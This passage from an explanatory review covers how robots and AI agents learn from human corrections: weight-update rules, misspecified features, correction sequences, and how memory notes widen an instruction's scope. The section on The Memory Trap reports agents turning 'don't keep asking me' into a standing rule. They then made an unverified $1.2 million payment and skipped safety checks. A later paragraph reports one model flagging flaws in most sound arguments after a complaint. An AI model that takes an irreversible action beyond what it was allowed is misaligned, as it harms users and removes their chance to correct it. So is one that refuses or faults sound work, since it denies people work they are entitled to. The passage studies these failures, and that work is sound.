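Calculating Jᵢ takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers therefore assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. The robot chooses again at every time step, so a person can correct the distance first and the height afterwards.

A simulated person tried to bring a coffee cup closer to the table but also tended to accidentally pull it towards her own body. She had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The two update rules performed identically when the simulated person made no accidental changes.

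Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the one-weight rule learned both more accurately. When only the height was wrong, the rule did less damage to the cup's already correct angle but learned the height less accurately. The robot may have ignored the change in height whenever a push happened to tilt the cup more.

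Participants reported having to undo fewer wrong lessons when the robot used the one-weight rule, though they pushed the robot for about as long and as hard under either rule. They knew which rule it was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to that rule.

The rule makes a person push more than once when she wants to change two things. If she did want the cup both lower and further from the laptop, her first push would teach the robot only about the distance. The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If a push meant to move the cup away moved it by only 0.1 and accidentally lowered it by 0.2, the robot would learn only to carry cups low.

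### Preferences the robot cannot represent

Choosing among the known features doesn't help if the person cares about a feature the robot doesn't measure. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot measures only the arm's height above the table. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot learns to move the arm closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still compares only the objectives it knows.

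In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot first check whether any feature it knew explained a person's push. Someone who wants the arm lower would push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to sink, she probably wanted something else.

Let u be her push, u\* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k the number of dimensions in which she can push. The robot's confidence that the push concerned a known feature depends on

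β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The formula comes from a model in which a push is less likely the more effort it wastes. The log probability of the push is −β(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β, plus a constant, and β̂ is the value of β that maximizes it.

In a simplified example, she can push in three dimensions and only the downward part affects the height. If she pushes sideways with a force of 10 and down with a force of 2, then ‖u‖² is 104, ‖u\*‖² is 4 and β̂ is 0.015. If she pushes down with 10 and sideways with 2, β̂ is 0.375, or 25 times as high.

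To interpret these values, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one particular feature of an arm's movement, then calculated β̂ as if the robot knew about different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting. From this data, the robot can estimate the probability p that a new push concerns a known feature. It then uses the update

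θ ← θ + αw[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)], with w = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

where A and B measure how well the change in features fits a relevant and an irrelevant push. If p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and if p is 0, the weights stay the same.

Twelve people also tested the method on a real robot arm, without knowing how it worked. When the robot's model lacked the feature they wanted to correct, the discounted update brought its movement closer to the desired one than the ordinary update did. When the model included the feature, the two updates did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the discounted update. Bobu and colleagues later extended the approach to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

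The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one, so the robot will come just as close to the person's body next time. It may also learn too little from clumsy people, because it can't use β̂ to tell a badly aimed push from one with an unknown purpose. If the person says "stay away from me", she names the missing feature, but the robot still needs a way to measure it.

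### Pushes that only make sense together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse before she can fix another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag, so she then moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first push by itself will infer that she doesn't mind a squashed bag.

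If the robot waited to learn only from the final path, it couldn't improve during the task. The final path may also be wrong in places, since the person guiding it can't correct both arms everywhere.

The paper's method instead scores the whole sequence of pushes so far. Let ξₜ be the path after push t, aₜ the push itself, K the number of pushes and R(ξₜ) the value of the path under one possible objective. Then

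D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

Here α is a discount that makes earlier paths count for less, and γ is the cost of effort. The robot compares D with D\*, the highest score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same objective:

P(pushes | objective) ≈ exp(D − D\*)

If nobody could have reached the dry side without a temporary squeeze, the squeeze is weak evidence that the person didn't want to protect the bag. An objective is less plausible if it would make some of the person's pushes wasted effort.

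In one test, nine people each corrected real robot arms in five attempts. The robots had to identify the person's objective from three candidates, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Evidence used | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Inferring the objective from each push separately was no better than guessing, and more pushes could make the inference worse. The right objective was sometimes the most probable at first, then became less probable than another after more pushes. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of pushes, because people could correct nearly everything.

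This evidence comes from few people, and the true objective was always among the three candidates. The method also has to calculate D\* for each candidate before the task starts, which would take much longer if the robot considered many combinations of weights.

### The scope of a correction

The same correction can apply for a few seconds or for years. When a developer tells a coding agent "don't touch that file", she may mean for this edit, for the rest of the task, or permanently. She may also have changed her mind, in which case the agent's earlier edit was not a mistake.

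Agents with memory often write notes about such instructions for later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those notes keep the instruction's original scope. An agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then gave the agent that note in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task.

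In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Its next task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but made the change in all ten runs with it.

Across 300 such scenarios, both models in the main comparison took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without memory. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on task type. The notes even led the agents to skip safety checks they could have run without bothering the user.

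A model judged 599 of the notes and rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction. This happened even when the instruction included a limit. After users said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

But wording the notes carefully would not be enough. Notes the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Agents given the full transcript of the earlier chore instead of a note also took unsafe actions, in 10% to 60% of runs. So the agents widened the scope both when writing notes and when acting on an accurate record.

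Complaints about quality had a similar effect. After a user described being harmed by feedback that missed errors, Opus 4.7's notes led it to report flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

These figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because Liang and colleagues chose tasks outside the scope of the original instruction and loaded the notes automatically. Also, five of the six models were from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes about confirmation, compared with 69% to 94% for the others, but its notes still increased unsafe actions. The researchers suggest, but did not test, recording the task and occasion with each permission and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference.

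Training on a correction can also make a model apply it too widely. *RLVF* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on short written feedback changed their behaviour on unrelated requests. Its method, C3PO, reduced the problem by generating two sets of training examples, one where the feedback applied and one where the model should answer as before.

### Corrections that agents fail to carry over

Agents also repeat mistakes that users have already corrected. *TellOnce* measured this with 19 coding tasks based on one developer's past sessions. The tasks contained 29 opportunities to follow a preference that the developer had expressed earlier, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The table shows averages for six models.

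| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and checks | 70.1% |

The agents still broke nearly half the preferences when they had exactly the relevant rules, so choosing too narrow a scope can't explain most of these failures. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then ignored it. The improvement in the last row may therefore come more from checking the agent's work than from stating the scope.

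TellOnce's procedure for storing corrections takes their scope into account. It treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as temporary, but turns "in this project, do not add new dependencies" into a rule for that project. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers in place, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. If the scope is still unclear after the system has searched the conversation, it stores no active rule. Each change must be based on the user's own words, and her current instructions override any stored rule.

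In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one user preference in 39.2% of rounds on one benchmark when it used the TellOnce memory system, compared with 81.5% when it used the best rival system. Its task scores were about the same with both. The violation rate counts only preferences the agent should have followed, so a rule applied where it didn't belong would show up only if it lowered the task score.

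Other systems limit where a correction applies in different ways. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) turns code reviewers' comments into stored rules, but only when a comment points to a general type of mistake rather than a single typo. It stores each rule with where it applies, the reason for it and the comment that prompted it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) saves the conditions under which a correction worked. If a database query for people aged "at least 18" wrongly leaves out 18-year-olds, the agent can reuse the fix for other "at least" requests but not for people "above 18". These corrections come from the language model rather than a person, and an automatic evaluator checks their results.

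When the scope of a correction is unclear, the agent can also ask the user, "Only for this task, or from now on?" The user can answer in seconds, and the answer can apply to many later tasks.

### When a partial correction is worse than none

For a robot that learns weights, simple geometry shows when a correction does harm. Let e be the difference between the weights the person wants and the robot's current weights, and let d be the change the robot makes after a push. The squared error goes from ‖e‖² to ‖e − d‖², so the correction brings the weights closer only if

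d·e > ‖d‖² / 2

In the coffee example, suppose the right weights are 0.60 for distance and zero for height. The careless push changes them by 0.60 and −0.30. The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.225, so the robot ends up closer to what she wants despite the side effect. If the push had lowered the cup by 0.25 instead of 0.1, the right side would be about 0.46, and ignoring the push would have been better. In general, when the intended change is the right size, a push does more harm than good if its side effect is larger than the intended change.

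Learning in smaller steps reduces this danger. Halving d halves the left side but quarters the right side, so a small enough step helps whenever the push points even slightly in the right direction. But if the person cares only about something the robot can't represent, and the robot's known weights are already right, then e is zero and a step of any size makes the weights worse.

As corrections accumulate, random side effects shrink relative to the intended changes. Over 25 similar pushes, the intended change adds up to 25 times that of a single push, while side effects that are equally likely to go either way add up to only about five times those of a single push. A consistent bias, such as always pulling the arm towards oneself, doesn't average out, so the person has to notice its effect and push the other way, as the simulated person with the coffee cup did.

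Two pushes that cancel physically may not cancel in the robot's weights. If the robot keeps the path produced by the first push until the second arrives, its updates add up to the difference between the final and original paths, so a temporary squeeze of the grocery bag causes no net change in the weights. But if the robot replans in between, the second push corrects a different path, and part of the mistaken update can remain.

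How the learner interprets a correction also matters. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that a corrected movement may be only an acceptable recovery, so a robot that copies it exactly may need further corrections.

Whether a stored rule helps or harms the user depends on where the agent applies it. Suppose a user tells an agent not to ask for confirmation, and the agent stores this as a rule. The rule saves her one minute on each of 99 chores, then allows a bad payment that takes ten hours to sort out. She has saved 99 minutes and lost 600, so she would have been better off if the agent had forgotten her instruction. The rule also removes the question that would have alerted her to the problem, so she may be unable to correct the agent until the money has gone.

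Once she finds out, telling the agent it was wrong may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested ways to undo claims that an agent had wrongly accepted from a user and saved. Editing the saved notes prevented more later failures than retracting the claim in conversation. Two rounds of editing lowered the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent system and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, though about three quarters of the claims remained in the notes. A single strong instruction given before the agent wrote its notes worked about as well as both rounds of editing.
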